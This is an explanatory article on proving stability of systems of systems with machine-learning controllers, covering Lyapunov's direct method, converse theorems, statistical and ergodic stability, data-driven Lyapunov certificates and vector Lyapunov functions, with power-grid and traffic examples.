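# Stability of AI-controlled systems of systems and the limits of Lyapunov analysis

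## Systems of systems, stability and Lyapunov functions

A system of systems is made up of parts that have separate owners and run and change independently, but affect one another. Power grids, road traffic, the Internet and fleets of software agents are examples. Engineers want to know whether such a system settles down again after a disturbance. A standard way to prove this in control theory, the mathematics of feedback, is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity comparable to energy that falls along every path the system can take until the system comes to rest. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the method in his doctoral thesis of 1892. It requires at least a rough knowledge of the equations that describe the system. Engineers are now handing control of some parts to machine-learning programs, whose behaviour can be hard to write down and may change while they run. Researchers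 disagree about how much of Lyapunov's method still applies to these systems.

A power grid makes a good test case. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, and the main real-time measure of the match, according to *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026), is the frequency of the alternating current. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops. The swing equation describes this. In a simplified form that treats the whole grid as one machine, it reads

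M ω′ = P_supply − P_demand − D ω

where ω is the deviation of the frequency from its nominal 50 or 60 hertz, ω′ is the rate at which that deviation changes, M is the inertia of the rotating machines and D is the damping. Solar farms and batteries feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters without a heavy rotor. As they replace turbines, M shrinks, and the same shortfall moves the frequency faster.

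Suppose four companies act on such a grid. A generating company sets the output of its plants with a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by a numerical reward). The network operator uses another program to adjust the admittance of transmission lines (how readily they carry current). A solar firm regulates local voltage with neural networks. A charging company's software charges electric cars during the cheapest hours and keeps learning from each day's prices. No company has seen another's code. Then a large power station disconnects. Each program reacts, which changes the measurements the others receive. Does the frequency return to its nominal value, and could anyone have proved beforehand that it would?

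Researchers have already built some of these pieces. The 2026 study of line admittances trains a controller like the operator's. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents neural voltage controllers with a proof of stability and tests them in a simulation of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego. The proof depends on a design framework that constrains every controller on the network, but the four companies have no common designer.

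### What makes the grid a system of systems

The usual definition of a system of systems goes back to *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998). Its parts must be operationally independent, meaning they could still do useful work if separated. They must also be managerially independent, meaning they are acquired and managed separately and actually run for their own purposes. Maier considered geographic spread as a third test and rejected it, so an air defence network whose radars and missile batteries keep their own command is a system of systems even if it is all on one warship.

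Later summaries often list five characteristics. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, adds three to Maier's two tests: geographic distribution, evolutionary development and emergent behaviour (behaviour of the whole that no part shows alone). It still treats Maier's two as decisive.

The characteristics have a different order of importance for a stability proof. Managerial independence is probably the most damaging, because an owner who can replace a controller overnight can also invalidate the equations in someone else's proof. Evolving membership is nearly as damaging. Maier points out that Internet nodes attach and detach at will, and a proof for ten controllers does not cover an eleventh. Distance matters mainly because it causes delay, and a late correction may push in the wrong direction if the error has changed sign. Operational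 independence helps slightly, because a part that works alone usually has stable behaviour of its own from which the proof can start. The purpose of the proof is to rule out an emergent behaviour, oscillation among parts that are each well behaved, so emergence is not one of its assumptions.

This danger is not new. Maier noted that distributed protocols such as TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data on the Internet, are very prone to collective phenomena in transmission and routing, and that engineers had to choose parameters carefully to keep the network from collapsing. Testing offers only partial protection, because the owners of the parts update them on their own schedules, and SEBoK describes full end-to-end testing after every such change as prohibitively costly for many large systems. Engineers must then rely on data from live operation, simulation, or mathematics.

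### Equilibrium and stability

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that, together with the system's equations, determines its future. For a power grid, these numbers include frequencies, voltages and the charge in each battery. A differential equation x′ = f(x) gives the rate of change of x at every state. An equilibrium is a state that the system does not leave unless disturbed, so f is zero there. By convention, engineers shift the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at x = 0.

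An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that trajectories starting within δ of the equilibrium stay within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and trajectories that start near it also converge to it. A hanging pendulum without friction is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push produces a small swing that never dies out. With friction, it is asymptotically stable. A pendulum balanced upright is at an unstable equilibrium, because even the slightest push makes it fall.

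The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. For example, the one-variable system x′ = −x + x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The state converges to 0 from any start between −1 and 1, and diverges from any start outside that range. A power grid with a small region of attraction can withstand ordinary fluctuations for years and still fail after one large fault, even though its equilibrium is asymptotically stable the whole time.

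### Lyapunov's direct method

To prove asymptotic stability, an engineer proposes a function V of the state and checks that V is zero at the equilibrium and that, everywhere else nearby, V is positive and decreases along every trajectory. If V never increases but may stay constant, the argument proves stability but not convergence. The engineer can check how V changes without computing any trajectories, because the chain rule gives its rate of change as the dot product of its gradient and f(x), which is known from the system's equations. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) attributes the method's strength to proving stability without solving the differential equation, which cannot be solved in closed form for most nonlinear systems.

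A small version of the grid shows the calculation. Let x₁ be the frequency deviation and x₂ the amount by which supply exceeds demand, in units that make every coefficient equal to one:

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂
x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂

The first line is the swing equation with M = D = 1. The second describes a controller that cuts output when the frequency is high and lets each correction fade. Try V = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the equilibrium. Then

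V′ = 2x₁(−x₁ + x₂) + 2x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₁² − 2x₂² = −2V

The cross terms, +2x₁x₂ and −2x₁x₂, cancel, so V shrinks as e^(−2t) and the distance from the origin shrinks as e^(−t). If a disturbance moves the state to x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4, the distance falls from 5 to about 1.8 after one unit of time and 0.25 after three. The same decay holds for every starting state, so the region of attraction is the whole plane.

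The cancellation comes from the way the two parts affect each other, and other couplings lack it. Consider two plants whose controllers each raise output when the other does:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 2x₂
x₂′ = 2x₁ − x₂

Without the connection, each deviation decays exactly as before. With it, if both deviations start at the same nonzero value s, both equations reduce to s′ = s and the deviations grow without limit. The connected system is therefore unstable even though each part is stable on its own. A certificate is any function or inequality whose checked properties prove a claim about the system, and a separate certificate for each controller does not prove that the grid is stable.

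### Stability, safety and performance

Stability is easy to confuse with safety. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial survey of machine learning in control, distinguishes stability, which concerns convergence to an equilibrium, from safety, which concerns keeping the state and inputs within limits at all times. A system that is within its limits now may still violate them later, because from some permitted states a violation is unavoidable. Researchers therefore prove safety by finding a forward invariant set, which is a set of states that no trajectory leaves once inside it, that lies entirely within the limits.

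The stable two-variable grid can fail this test. If it starts at the right frequency with a surplus of 5 (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 5), the frequency deviation follows 5e^(−t) sin t and peaks at about 1.6 before it dies away. Protective relays set to disconnect generators at a deviation of 1 will therefore do so. The proof of asymptotic stability still holds for the original equations, but they no longer describe the grid. Conversely, a system that oscillates forever within its limits is safe but never converges.

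Performance is a separate property that concerns cost, speed or energy use, which reinforcement learning usually optimises through its reward. A grid that holds its frequency is stable even if it burns the most expensive fuel available, and a controller with an excellent average reward may have no formal guarantees.

### When nobody can find a Lyapunov function

The direct method includes no procedure for finding V. For a linear system x′ = Ax, where A is a constant matrix, an engineer can find V with algebra, by picking any positive definite matrix Q and solving AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. A positive definite solution exists exactly when the origin is asymptotically stable, and V = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function. In the stable example above, P is the identity matrix and Q is twice the identity. Nonlinear systems have no comparable general procedure, so engineers rely on physical insight, luck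 and, increasingly, computation.

Failing to find a Lyapunov function is therefore weak evidence that a system is unstable. In the system x₁′ = −x₁ + 3x₂, x₂′ = −x₂, the second variable decays by itself and the first follows it to zero, so the origin is asymptotically stable. V = x₁² + x₂² fails as a Lyapunov function because its rate of change is +2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But V = x₁² + 4x₂², which gives the second variable more weight, proves that the origin is asymptotically stable.

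Converse theorems make the point general by assuming stability and proving that a Lyapunov function exists. According to Kellett's history, José Luis Massera gave the first such theorem for asymptotic stability, for systems whose equations are constant or periodic in time. In the mid-1950s, Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil extended it almost simultaneously. If f is continuous and the equilibrium is uniformly globally asymptotically stable (convergence from every starting state, at a pace that does not depend on the starting time), a smooth Lyapunov function exists. So failing to find a Lyapunov function does not show that none exists. When f is continuous, none exists only if the equilibrium lacks that kind of stability.

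Massera's construction also explains why the theorem is little help to someone who needs an actual function. He took

V(x) = ∫ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ, with τ running from 0 to infinity

where φ(τ, x) is the state reached after time τ from the start x, and α is a suitably chosen scaling function. V adds up all the distance from equilibrium that still lies ahead. As time passes, less lies ahead, and V falls. But anyone who wants to compute it must already know every future trajectory, which is the knowledge that the direct method was meant to do without. Kellett treats existence as largely settled for ordinary differential equations by the end of the 1950s and construction as a subject of continuing research.

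Some methods partly bridge this gap. In the 1960s English-speaking engineers gained access to a method by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov, which characterises a Lyapunov function V through a partial differential equation and recovers the full region of attraction. V rises to exactly 1 at the region's edge. For the earlier example x′ = −x + x³, the function V = x² satisfies these conditions. Its rate of change, −2x²(1 − x²), is negative everywhere between −1 and 1 except at zero, and V reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, beyond which the state escapes. Few real systems have such a simple solution.

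### Disturbances and gain

So far the systems have run undisturbed. A real grid never does, and a learned model of it is never exact. Input-to-state stability covers both cases. In words, the state stays within a bound made of two parts: a share of its starting value that decays with time, plus a function of the largest disturbance so far. Schoellig and colleagues write it for systems that move in discrete steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With the equilibrium at zero, it becomes

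|xₖ| ≤ β(|x₀|, k) + γ(largest |wⱼ| with j < k)

Here w is the disturbance. The function β increases with its first argument and decays to zero as k increases. The function γ is increasing, with γ(0) = 0. Control engineers call γ the gain because it describes how much a component can amplify a signal passing through it.

For the system xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + wₖ, the bound on |xₖ| is 0.5ᵏ|x₀| plus twice the largest disturbance. The gain is therefore 2, so disturbances no larger than 0.1 eventually leave the state within 0.2 of equilibrium. If 0.5 is replaced by 0.9, the gain rises to 10. The second component is still stable by itself, but it can disturb a neighbouring component up to five times as much.

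Much of the later argument about AI relies on this definition, because w can include more than outside disturbances. Schoellig and colleagues also include model error, so a controller designed from an imperfect learned model can still have a proof, provided that someone can bound the error. In a system of systems, w can also stand for everything the neighbours do. But the neighbours react in turn to x, so engineers can't simply assume a bound on their signals, and whether the proof works depends on the size of the gains around the loop.

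### Three kinds of AI component

"AI-controlled" covers components that pose quite different problems for a proof.

A frozen network is a trained neural network that no longer changes. For example, once training ends, the controller in the 2026 study of line admittances selects the lines and the size of each adjustment in a single calculation. Such a network is a fixed function u = π(x) from measurements to actions. Inserting it into the equations of the grid gives an ordinary dynamical system, though it may be very large and awkward to work with. Lyapunov's theory does not exclude such systems, but training alone does not prove that they are stable. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the system, as "none intrinsic". Yuan and colleagues obtain guarantees from the architecture by using input convex neural networks,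 whose output is a convex function of the input, and building them so that the stability constraints hold by design.

An online learner, like the charging company's software, is a program that keeps learning while it operates. Its parameters θ change with the data, which depend on its own actions. An engineer can model this by including θ in the state, but this may add millions of dimensions and requires θ to stop changing at the equilibrium. The engineer can instead treat the controller as a function that varies with time. For this second approach, the standard theorem in Kellett's survey requires a function V(x, t) that always lies between two fixed functions of |x| and decreases at least as fast as a third. Checking this in advance requires knowing limits on what the program may learn in the future.

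A language-model agent that sets goals or parameters for other controllers acts one level higher. It might read a weather warning and a market notice, then instruct the voltage controllers to hold a different target. Each new target moves the equilibrium, and a Lyapunov function that measured distance from the old equilibrium may jump upwards. If the agent also alters the controllers' parameters, it changes f as well. The underlying model's weights may well be frozen, but the agent is still not a frozen network in the sense above, because its instructions also depend on a growing record of text and messages. Engineers have an equation of motion for a turbine but not for that record, so they can more easily treat the agent as an outside source of changes and limit the size and frequency of those changes.

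### What a classical proof assumes

The worked examples quietly relied on four assumptions, and the four-company grid strains each of them.

1. A known state. V is a function of x, so someone has to measure or estimate x. In the grid the state includes the charge of private batteries and the parameters of the online learner, and no single company has access to all of it.
2. A known model, or one with a bounded error. Without f, or at least a range within which f must lie, nobody can check that V falls.
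3. An equilibrium. Demand and prices move all day, and programs that trade against one another may have no resting point. The engineer can sometimes substitute a moving target or a set of acceptable states, but has to say which.
4. A fixed interconnection, or one that varies within known bounds. The sign and strength of the coupling separated the stable pair of equations from the unstable pair. A company that joins the market, or a line that trips, changes both.

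Engineers and theorists respond to these difficulties in three ways. Some hold that Lyapunov analysis is unusable for AI-controlled systems of systems and want to replace it with a statistical analysis of the whole. Others extend it by using a separate Lyapunov function for each part, bounding the coupling between parts, and searching by computer for functions that no one could find by hand. A third group would confine the AI behind verified limits, so that the classical proof has to cover only the actions that can reach the physical system.

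## The case for replacing Lyapunov analysis with statistical stability

*Stability of artificial intelligence controlled systems* (Jirovsky and Jirovsky, 2022), a short conference paper from the Czech Technical University in Prague, bluntly rejects Lyapunov analysis for AI-controlled systems of systems. They argue that such a system is stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in its next state, and that engineers should ask whether it is statistically stable. A system is statistically stable if the probability distribution over its states settles, even if individual trajectories do not. On a statistically stable motorway, for example, cars would keep braking and bunching indefinitely, but the share of time with a traffic jam would approach a fixed value.

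### The argument of the 2022 paper

Jirovsky and Jirovsky start from the claim that an AI program's author cannot predict or even estimate its next steps, which they consider a basic feature of such programs rather than a fault. They add that the links between the systems and the set of possible states both change during operation. An engineer looking for a Lyapunov function would then lack the equations, the interconnection and the list of state variables.

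Their model treats each system as a simple automaton, a device with a finite list of states, and links it to its neighbours. A local function determines each automaton's next state from the states around it. If the automata are spread over a plane and each state is drawn as a height, stability means that the heights stay between a lower and an upper bound. To represent AI, the paper replaces the local function with a matrix of probabilities. Citing a 1980 monograph by V. Z. Aladyev, the two engineers hold that every structure of this kind is equivalent to some Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. They call the system of systems stable if and only if that chain converges.

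The paper mentions Lyapunov functions once, in a footnote. It acknowledges that engineers usually use them to study large systems, but says "we believe that such analysis will not be usable" where AI or a self-learning program is in control. It gives no proof of this and no example of a system on which the method fails. The abstract of *Stability of artificial intelligence controlled systems* mentions an analysis by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices that engineers often use to compute Lyapunov functions. The published text contains no such analysis.

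Proponents of the proposed criterion admit that it has problems too. They know the possible states at the start but not how many there will be much later, and some states may disappear and return. They conclude that long-run stability may be impossible to decide in reasonable time, and that researchers should therefore turn from mathematical proof to psychology, particularly Irving Janis's work on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to ignore alternatives and discourage dissent.

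These premises are as much of a problem for a Markov chain as for a Lyapunov function. A frozen network can be unpredictable to its designers without being random, because it returns the same output for the same input. Treating it as random requires probabilities, which have to come from data or from a model, but one of the argument's starting premises is that such knowledge is unavailable. If the links change arbitrarily, the transition probabilities change with them, and the usual convergence theorems assume that these probabilities are fixed. The vanishing states are less of a problem, because a modeller can often list every configuration at the outset, including those in which some controller is absent, and let the chain move between them.

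### Why an average may be the best available

A better case for statistical stability needs no claim about the nature of AI. In the grid with four companies, nobody can see the whole state, owners replace their software without consulting one another, and demand fluctuates randomly all day. Convergence to an equilibrium is therefore the wrong requirement. Take the system xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + wₖ, where a coin toss at each step sets wₖ to +0.1 or −0.1. The state never comes to rest, but from any starting state its distribution approaches a uniform distribution between −0.2 and 0.2. A proof about the distribution describes this system better than a proof of asymptotic stability, which would apply only if wₖ were zero.

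An average guarantee can also exist where a worst-case guarantee cannot. Let x be the number of electric cars waiting to charge, in thousands. In a good period the charging software halves the queue and one thousand new cars arrive, so x becomes 0.5x + 1. In a bad period the queue grows by half, to 1.5x. No proof can cover every sequence of periods, because an unbroken run of bad ones makes the queue grow without limit. Now suppose that each period is good with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The average logarithm of the growth factor is

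0.6 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 1.5 ≈ −0.25

The gap between two queues of different lengths that go through the same periods therefore shrinks by about 22% per period in the long run, and the distribution settles to the same shape whatever the starting length. For an open system, whose owners will not accept limits on each step, this may be the only kind of guarantee available.

However, stability depends entirely on the odds of a bad period. If the software learns a pricing strategy that makes 70% of periods bad, the average logarithm rises to about +0.08 and the queue grows without limit. Programs that learn from one another may keep changing these odds and have no common equilibrium to settle into.

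Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, give this position some support. They point out that control theory relies on explicit mathematical descriptions of a system, whereas a neural network describes it only implicitly. They conclude that existing methods, including work on Lyapunov stability, do not apply universally to AI systems, and they want to reinterpret stability. But they propose a wider theory modeled on control theory, so their criticism of its current scope is not an argument for discarding it.

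### Populations under a common signal

Much of the mathematics behind the statistical position concerns populations that respond to one signal. In *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018) consider a central authority that shares a limited resource, such as charging capacity, among many agents. The population is too large to track agent by agent but too small to model as a fluid. The authority measures only total use, smoothed by a filter, and broadcasts a signal such as a price. The agents do not communicate, and each responds at random with probabilities that depend on the signal.

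Fioravanti and colleagues want total use to stay near its target and each agent's average use to approach a constant that does not depend on how the system started. Without the second condition, an operator cannot write a contract that promises a customer anything definite. The relevant property is unique ergodicity. In their sense, a system is uniquely ergodic if it has exactly one invariant distribution (one that stays the same from one step to the next), every starting distribution converges to it, and long-run averages agree with it from every starting state. *On Unique Ergodicity Of Coupled AIMD Flows* (2022) compares ergodicity, roughly, to independence of initial conditions in an ordinary differential equation.

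Integral control can destroy this property. An integral controller adds up past errors and keeps adjusting its signal until they cancel. Industry uses it widely because it removes steady errors, but the effect of the running total's starting value never fades. Suppose ten agents switch on or off, the filter averages the last two counts, and the target is 5. Every error is then a multiple of 0.5, so a running total that starts at 0 is always a multiple of 0.5, while one that starts at 0.2 can only take values such as −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. The two totals can never meet, so the system cannot converge to a single distribution from both starts.

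The theorem covers agents with finitely many actions and filters with finite memory, provided that all possible errors are multiples of a common unit. This condition holds whenever the constants are rational numbers, as they are on a digital computer. Fioravanti and colleagues add that the common unit may be smaller than the machine's precision, in which case the computer may behave in ways the theorem does not predict.

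Their simulation shows how the loss affects individual agents. When the signal is very high, each of the first five agents is active with probability 0.97 and each of the other five with probability 0.03. When it is very low, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98. The expected number of active agents is exactly 5 in both cases, so the controller has no average error to correct and the same group can keep the resource. In 2,000 simulated runs, total use met its target on average, but the controller's starting value still determined how much the first agent received after 1,000 steps. The theorem is needed because a simulation of that length cannot distinguish a permanent dependence on the starting value from one that fades slowly.

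The remedy in the example is a controller that lets each past error fade by 1% per step. After 1,000 steps, less than 0.01% of the original error remains, and the agents' shares become predictable. But total use now misses its target by a steady amount, an error that integral control is meant to remove. The designer therefore has to choose between meeting the target for total use and making each agent's share predictable.

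This choice matters to grid operators. *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation and Operations of Virtual Power Plants* (2021) applies the negative result to virtual power plants, which are collections of small generators and adjustable loads run as a single plant. It notes that leading control systems in power generation use integral action. In a related setting, *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing* (2020) warns that without ergodicity some agents may monopolise the resource, and an operator who looked only at total load would not notice.

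In the linear case, Fioravanti and colleagues prove that the system is uniquely ergodic if the agents, the filter and the controller are each stable, every response has at least some fixed positive probability, and these probabilities vary smoothly enough with the signal. The probabilities for a given signal must also stay the same over time. An online learner violates this assumption unless the modeller includes its parameters in the state, and a software update violates it outright.

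The agents also have to respond independently once they have received the signal. This condition expresses the worry about groupthink mathematically. If 1,000 cars each charge with probability 0.5 and choose independently, the average number charging is 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. If they all run the same program and make the same choice, the average is still 500, but the number at any moment is either 0 or 1,000. The distribution may settle in both cases, but a transformer could be sized for much less than the whole fleet only if the cars choose independently.

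A single authority over a population is also simpler than a system of systems. *Unique Ergodicity in the Interconnections of Ensembles with Applications to Two-Sided Markets* (2021) extends the approach to interconnected populations, with online labour platforms as an example. *Coupled AIMD Flows* describes the ergodic behaviour of several coupled feedback systems as a new question for control theory.

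### Guarantees from observed behaviour

All of these theorems need a model of the agents. In *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018) try to do without one. They ask what they can prove about a system with unknown equations from a finite number of observed trajectories. At each step, the system multiplies its state by one of several matrices, called modes, and the engineer sees neither the matrices nor the order in which they occur. The system is stable exactly when its joint spectral radius, the largest long-run growth factor per step that any sequence of modes can produce, is below 1.

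In the simplest version, the engineer draws random starting states of length 1 and records where each goes in one step. A computer then searches for a positive definite matrix P and the smallest factor γ such that xᵀPx after each recorded step is at most γ² times its previous value. Some unsampled states may violate this inequality, so Kenanian and colleagues calculate how large the violating portion could be at a chosen level of confidence, and raise γ to allow for it.

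One test used a system with four state variables and six modes, whose true radius was about 0.918. At 95% confidence, the bound first fell below 1 after 5,820 samples. Across 10,000 randomly generated systems, the bound was correct 9,921 times, which is above the 95% confidence level because the calculation assumes the worst arrangement of unseen states. The method also worked on a controller that shared a wireless channel with other users, where about 500 samples were enough.

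The method uses samples instead of a model to give a guarantee for a black box, with a stated probability of error. It still uses a Lyapunov argument, because xᵀPx is a quadratic Lyapunov function of the same form as those used for linear systems with known equations.

It also relies heavily on the modes being linear. Kenanian and colleagues give an example in which one variable shrinks by a factor of 0.14 at each step while the other grows by 1.35. If the growth factor is instead 1.001, the squared distance from the equilibrium falls in about 97% of directions, yet every trajectory diverges unless it starts exactly on the shrinking axis. A function that falls almost everywhere may therefore fail to prove stability. With linear modes, samples can support conclusions about other states because doubling a state doubles its successor, and the successors of two states determine those of all the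 states between them. A general neural controller has neither property, so even thousands of good samples provide much less evidence about the states in between.

The other assumptions concern what the samples can contain. The engineer needs an upper limit on the number of modes and a minimum probability for each. If a mode occurs once in 10,000 steps, there is about a 56% chance that it won't appear in any of 5,820 one-step samples. And if an owner installs new software after the sampling, the guarantee still applies to the old modes.

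The original proof also contained an error. Berger and Wang (2022), in *Comments on "Data driven stability analysis of black-box switched linear systems"*, point out that a central step applied a theorem about convex optimisation to a non-convex problem. They recover the conclusion under the extra assumption that no mode is a diagonalisable matrix whose eigenvalues all have the same absolute value. They expect this assumption to hold in most practical situations.

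Later work has loosened other restrictions. Some stable switched systems have no common quadratic Lyapunov function, so *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) searches among polynomials of higher degree. Banse, Wang and Jungers (2022), in *Black-box stability analysis of hybrid systems with sample-based multiple Lyapunov functions*, study systems that can switch only in certain orders. Vuille, Berger and Jungers, in *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme*, choose the sampling distribution by optimisation, because sampling all directions equally tends to produce an ill-conditioned Lyapunov function, one that is far more sensitive in some directions than in others. In each case the researchers improved the guarantee by finding a better Lyapunov function or a better way to fit one.

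### A chain can converge to permanent congestion

Suppose that the modelling problems are solved and someone knows the Markov chain exactly. Convergence is still a poor definition of stability. Consider a road network with two states, normal and congested. In each one-minute step, a normal network becomes congested with probability 0.02 and a congested one returns to normal with probability 0.08. If p is the long-run probability of congestion, the flows in the two directions have to balance:

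0.02(1 − p) = 0.08p

This gives p = 0.2. The chain converges quickly, because the distance from 0.2 shrinks by a tenth at every step. A network that starts out normal is congested with probability 0.13 after ten minutes and 0.199 after fifty. The network is stable by Jirovsky and Jirovsky's criterion, even though it is congested 20% of the time.

If the return probability is 0, the chain still converges, since the probability of congestion after k steps is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which approaches 1. Its unique invariant distribution puts all of the probability on the congested state. The network therefore passes the test even though it jams after fifty minutes on average and never recovers.

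Suppose a network always switches between normal and congested every minute. The criterion classifies it as unstable, although it is congested only half the time, because its distribution never settles if the starting state is known. Jirovsky and Jirovsky begin their conclusion with a different definition, that a bounded input should produce a bounded output, and present convergence as a more specific version of it. The two are separate properties, because every chain with finitely many states is bounded, whether or not it converges.

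The long-run share also doesn't show how long each jam lasts. Dividing both probabilities by 100, to 0.0002 and 0.0008, still leaves the network congested 20% of the time, but it lengthens the average jam from 12.5 minutes to 1,250, or nearly 21 hours. Commuters may tolerate the short jams, and an ambulance service could plan around them. A useful statistical standard would therefore have to specify which states are acceptable, how much time the system may spend outside them, and how long it may take to return.

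### Foster's condition is a Lyapunov argument

The main reply to the claim that statistical analysis should replace Lyapunov analysis comes from the theory of Markov chains itself. A chain with a few states needs only algebra, as above. For chains with infinitely many states, mathematicians commonly prove convergence with the Foster–Lyapunov drift condition. It requires a function V of the state that is never negative, a number ε > 0 and a finite set C of states such that

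E[V(Xₖ₊₁) | Xₖ = x] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside C

where E[ · | Xₖ = x] is the average over the possible next states when the present state is x. Inside C, V may rise, but its expected next value has to be finite. If the chain can get from every state to every other, the condition guarantees that it keeps returning to C, with an expected waiting time of at most V(x)/ε from a state x outside it, and that it has exactly one invariant distribution. If the chain also does not cycle with a fixed period, its distribution converges from every start. Chains on a continuous state space need a similar condition with further technical requirements on C.

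V plays the same role as in Lyapunov's direct method, but it has to fall only on average and only outside the central set C. The condition must exempt C because a nonnegative function cannot keep falling by ε forever.

The charging queue shows how this works. Take V(x) = x. The expected queue after one period is

0.6(0.5x + 1) + 0.4(1.5x) = 0.9x + 0.6

so the expected change is 0.6 − 0.1x. Whenever the queue is 10 or longer, it falls by at least 0.4 on average. A system for which no worst-case Lyapunov proof could exist thus has a simple average one. The same line of algebra gives the long-run average queue, which solves x = 0.9x + 0.6 and equals 6, or 6,000 cars. Bare convergence supplies no such figure.

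The average of x², however, grows without limit, because its coefficient after one period is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 1.05. The queue settles to a distribution with a finite mean and infinite variance, and enormous queues keep recurring. An operator whose car park holds 20,000 cars would want to know this before accepting a certificate of statistical stability.

Kungurtsev, Marecek and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to controlled populations in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles in the Presence of Non-linear Filters*, extending the earlier work to nonlinear controllers and filters. Each combination of the agents' possible responses defines a deterministic system, which Kungurtsev and colleagues assume is stable. A converse theorem then provides a Lyapunov function for each system, and they combine these functions into one stochastic Lyapunov function that falls on average. They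 describe their conditions as relatively strong, and one version also limits how far any single combination may spread two nearby states apart. The linear theorem of Fioravanti and colleagues relies on average contraction instead of a drift condition, but the distance between two trajectories plays much the same role as the Lyapunov function, because the proof follows from that distance shrinking on average.

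Foster's condition also has a converse. If the chain returns to C in finite expected time, then the expected time to reach C is a suitable V, since it falls by exactly one per step on average outside C. This V has the same drawback as Massera's construction for differential equations. A suitable V may therefore be hard to find, but one always exists for chains of this kind.

A narrower version of the argument holds for open systems under constant random disturbance. Requiring V to fall along every trajectory is often too strict for them, and a guarantee about the distribution of states is then the natural replacement. The engineer needs to know how an AI component's actions change V on average, but not what the component will do next. This still requires known or bounded probabilities for the component's behaviour. Without them, neither Foster's condition nor the test for a convergent chain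 can be applied, so such a component gives no reason to prefer the convergence test.

### Unpredictable but bounded

Unpredictability is also less of an obstacle to ordinary Lyapunov analysis than the 2022 paper assumes. In the study of integral control, ten agents become active at random, but their total always lies between 0 and 10. Many AI components have similar limits. For example, a charging program can draw no more current than the cable allows, whatever it has learned.

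Input-to-state stability was designed for such cases. In the earlier system xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + wₖ, the state ends up within 0.2 of equilibrium if no input exceeds 0.1 in size. Suppose an AI program chooses w. The bound holds even if its programmers can't predict any of its choices, and even if the program changes its strategy every hour or tries to do harm, because the proof uses only the size of w and assumes no probabilities. In this respect, input-to-state stability requires weaker assumptions than the statistical approach.

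A limit on the output is not enough if the rest of the system is unstable. If 0.5 is replaced with 1.1, an input of −0.1 is just enough to hold the state at 1, and no permitted input can bring it back from beyond 1. Even from a smaller starting value, a badly chosen sequence of inputs will push the state past that point, so the engineer has to know something about how the program chooses them. In a system of systems, where the neighbours react to the component's output, a proof also needs a bound on the component's gain.

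## Proving the whole stable from its parts

Since the early 1960s, control theorists have used bounds of this kind to prove large systems stable. They find a Lyapunov function for each subsystem separately, then limit how strongly the subsystems can affect one another. As with bounded inputs, they don't have to predict what a component will do next.

### Vector Lyapunov functions

A vector Lyapunov function is a list of Lyapunov functions, one for each subsystem, which engineers analyse together with bounds on the coupling between subsystems. Richard Bellman in the United States and Vladimir Matrosov in the Soviet Union both published the basic idea in 1962. *Computation of Linear Comparison Equations for Stability Analysis of Interconnected Systems* (Kundu and Anghel, 2015) describes the traditional procedure, which has four steps.

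1. Disconnect the subsystems on paper and find a function vᵢ for each. It has to lie between mᵢ|xᵢ| and Mᵢ|xᵢ| and fall at a rate of at least cᵢ|xᵢ|. On its own, vᵢ then shrinks at a relative rate of at least cᵢ/Mᵢ.
2. Reconnect them and bound the coupling. If subsystem j can raise vᵢ at a rate of at most dᵢⱼ|xⱼ|, it can raise it at a rate of at most (dᵢⱼ/mⱼ)vⱼ.
3. Put these numbers into a comparison matrix Λ, with −cᵢ/Mᵢ on the diagonal and dᵢⱼ/mⱼ everywhere else. The first two steps now say that v′ ≤ Λv, row by row.
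4. Check whether every eigenvalue of Λ has a negative real part. If so, the whole system converges to its equilibrium from any start in a region that trajectories cannot leave and where the bounds hold.

The last step relies on a comparison lemma. Let w follow the linear equation w′ = Λw from the same starting values as v. Because the off-diagonal entries of Λ are never negative, increasing one component never reduces the growth rate of the others, so v never exceeds w in any component. If w goes to zero, v must too. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof and lists an equivalent test, which requires positive numbers pᵢ that make every entry of Λp negative.

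These numbers also define a box-shaped safe region. If vᵢ reaches pᵢ while every other function is at or below its own limit, vᵢ must fall, so no trajectory leaves the box. Each owner therefore has its own limit, which does not depend on where the neighbours are within theirs. *Lyapunov-based analysis of functional stability for edge computing systems* (Bychkov, 2026) applies a similar condition to software services on small servers near their users. Its variables measure how far each service has dropped below its normal quality, and no shortfall may grow once it reaches its limit.

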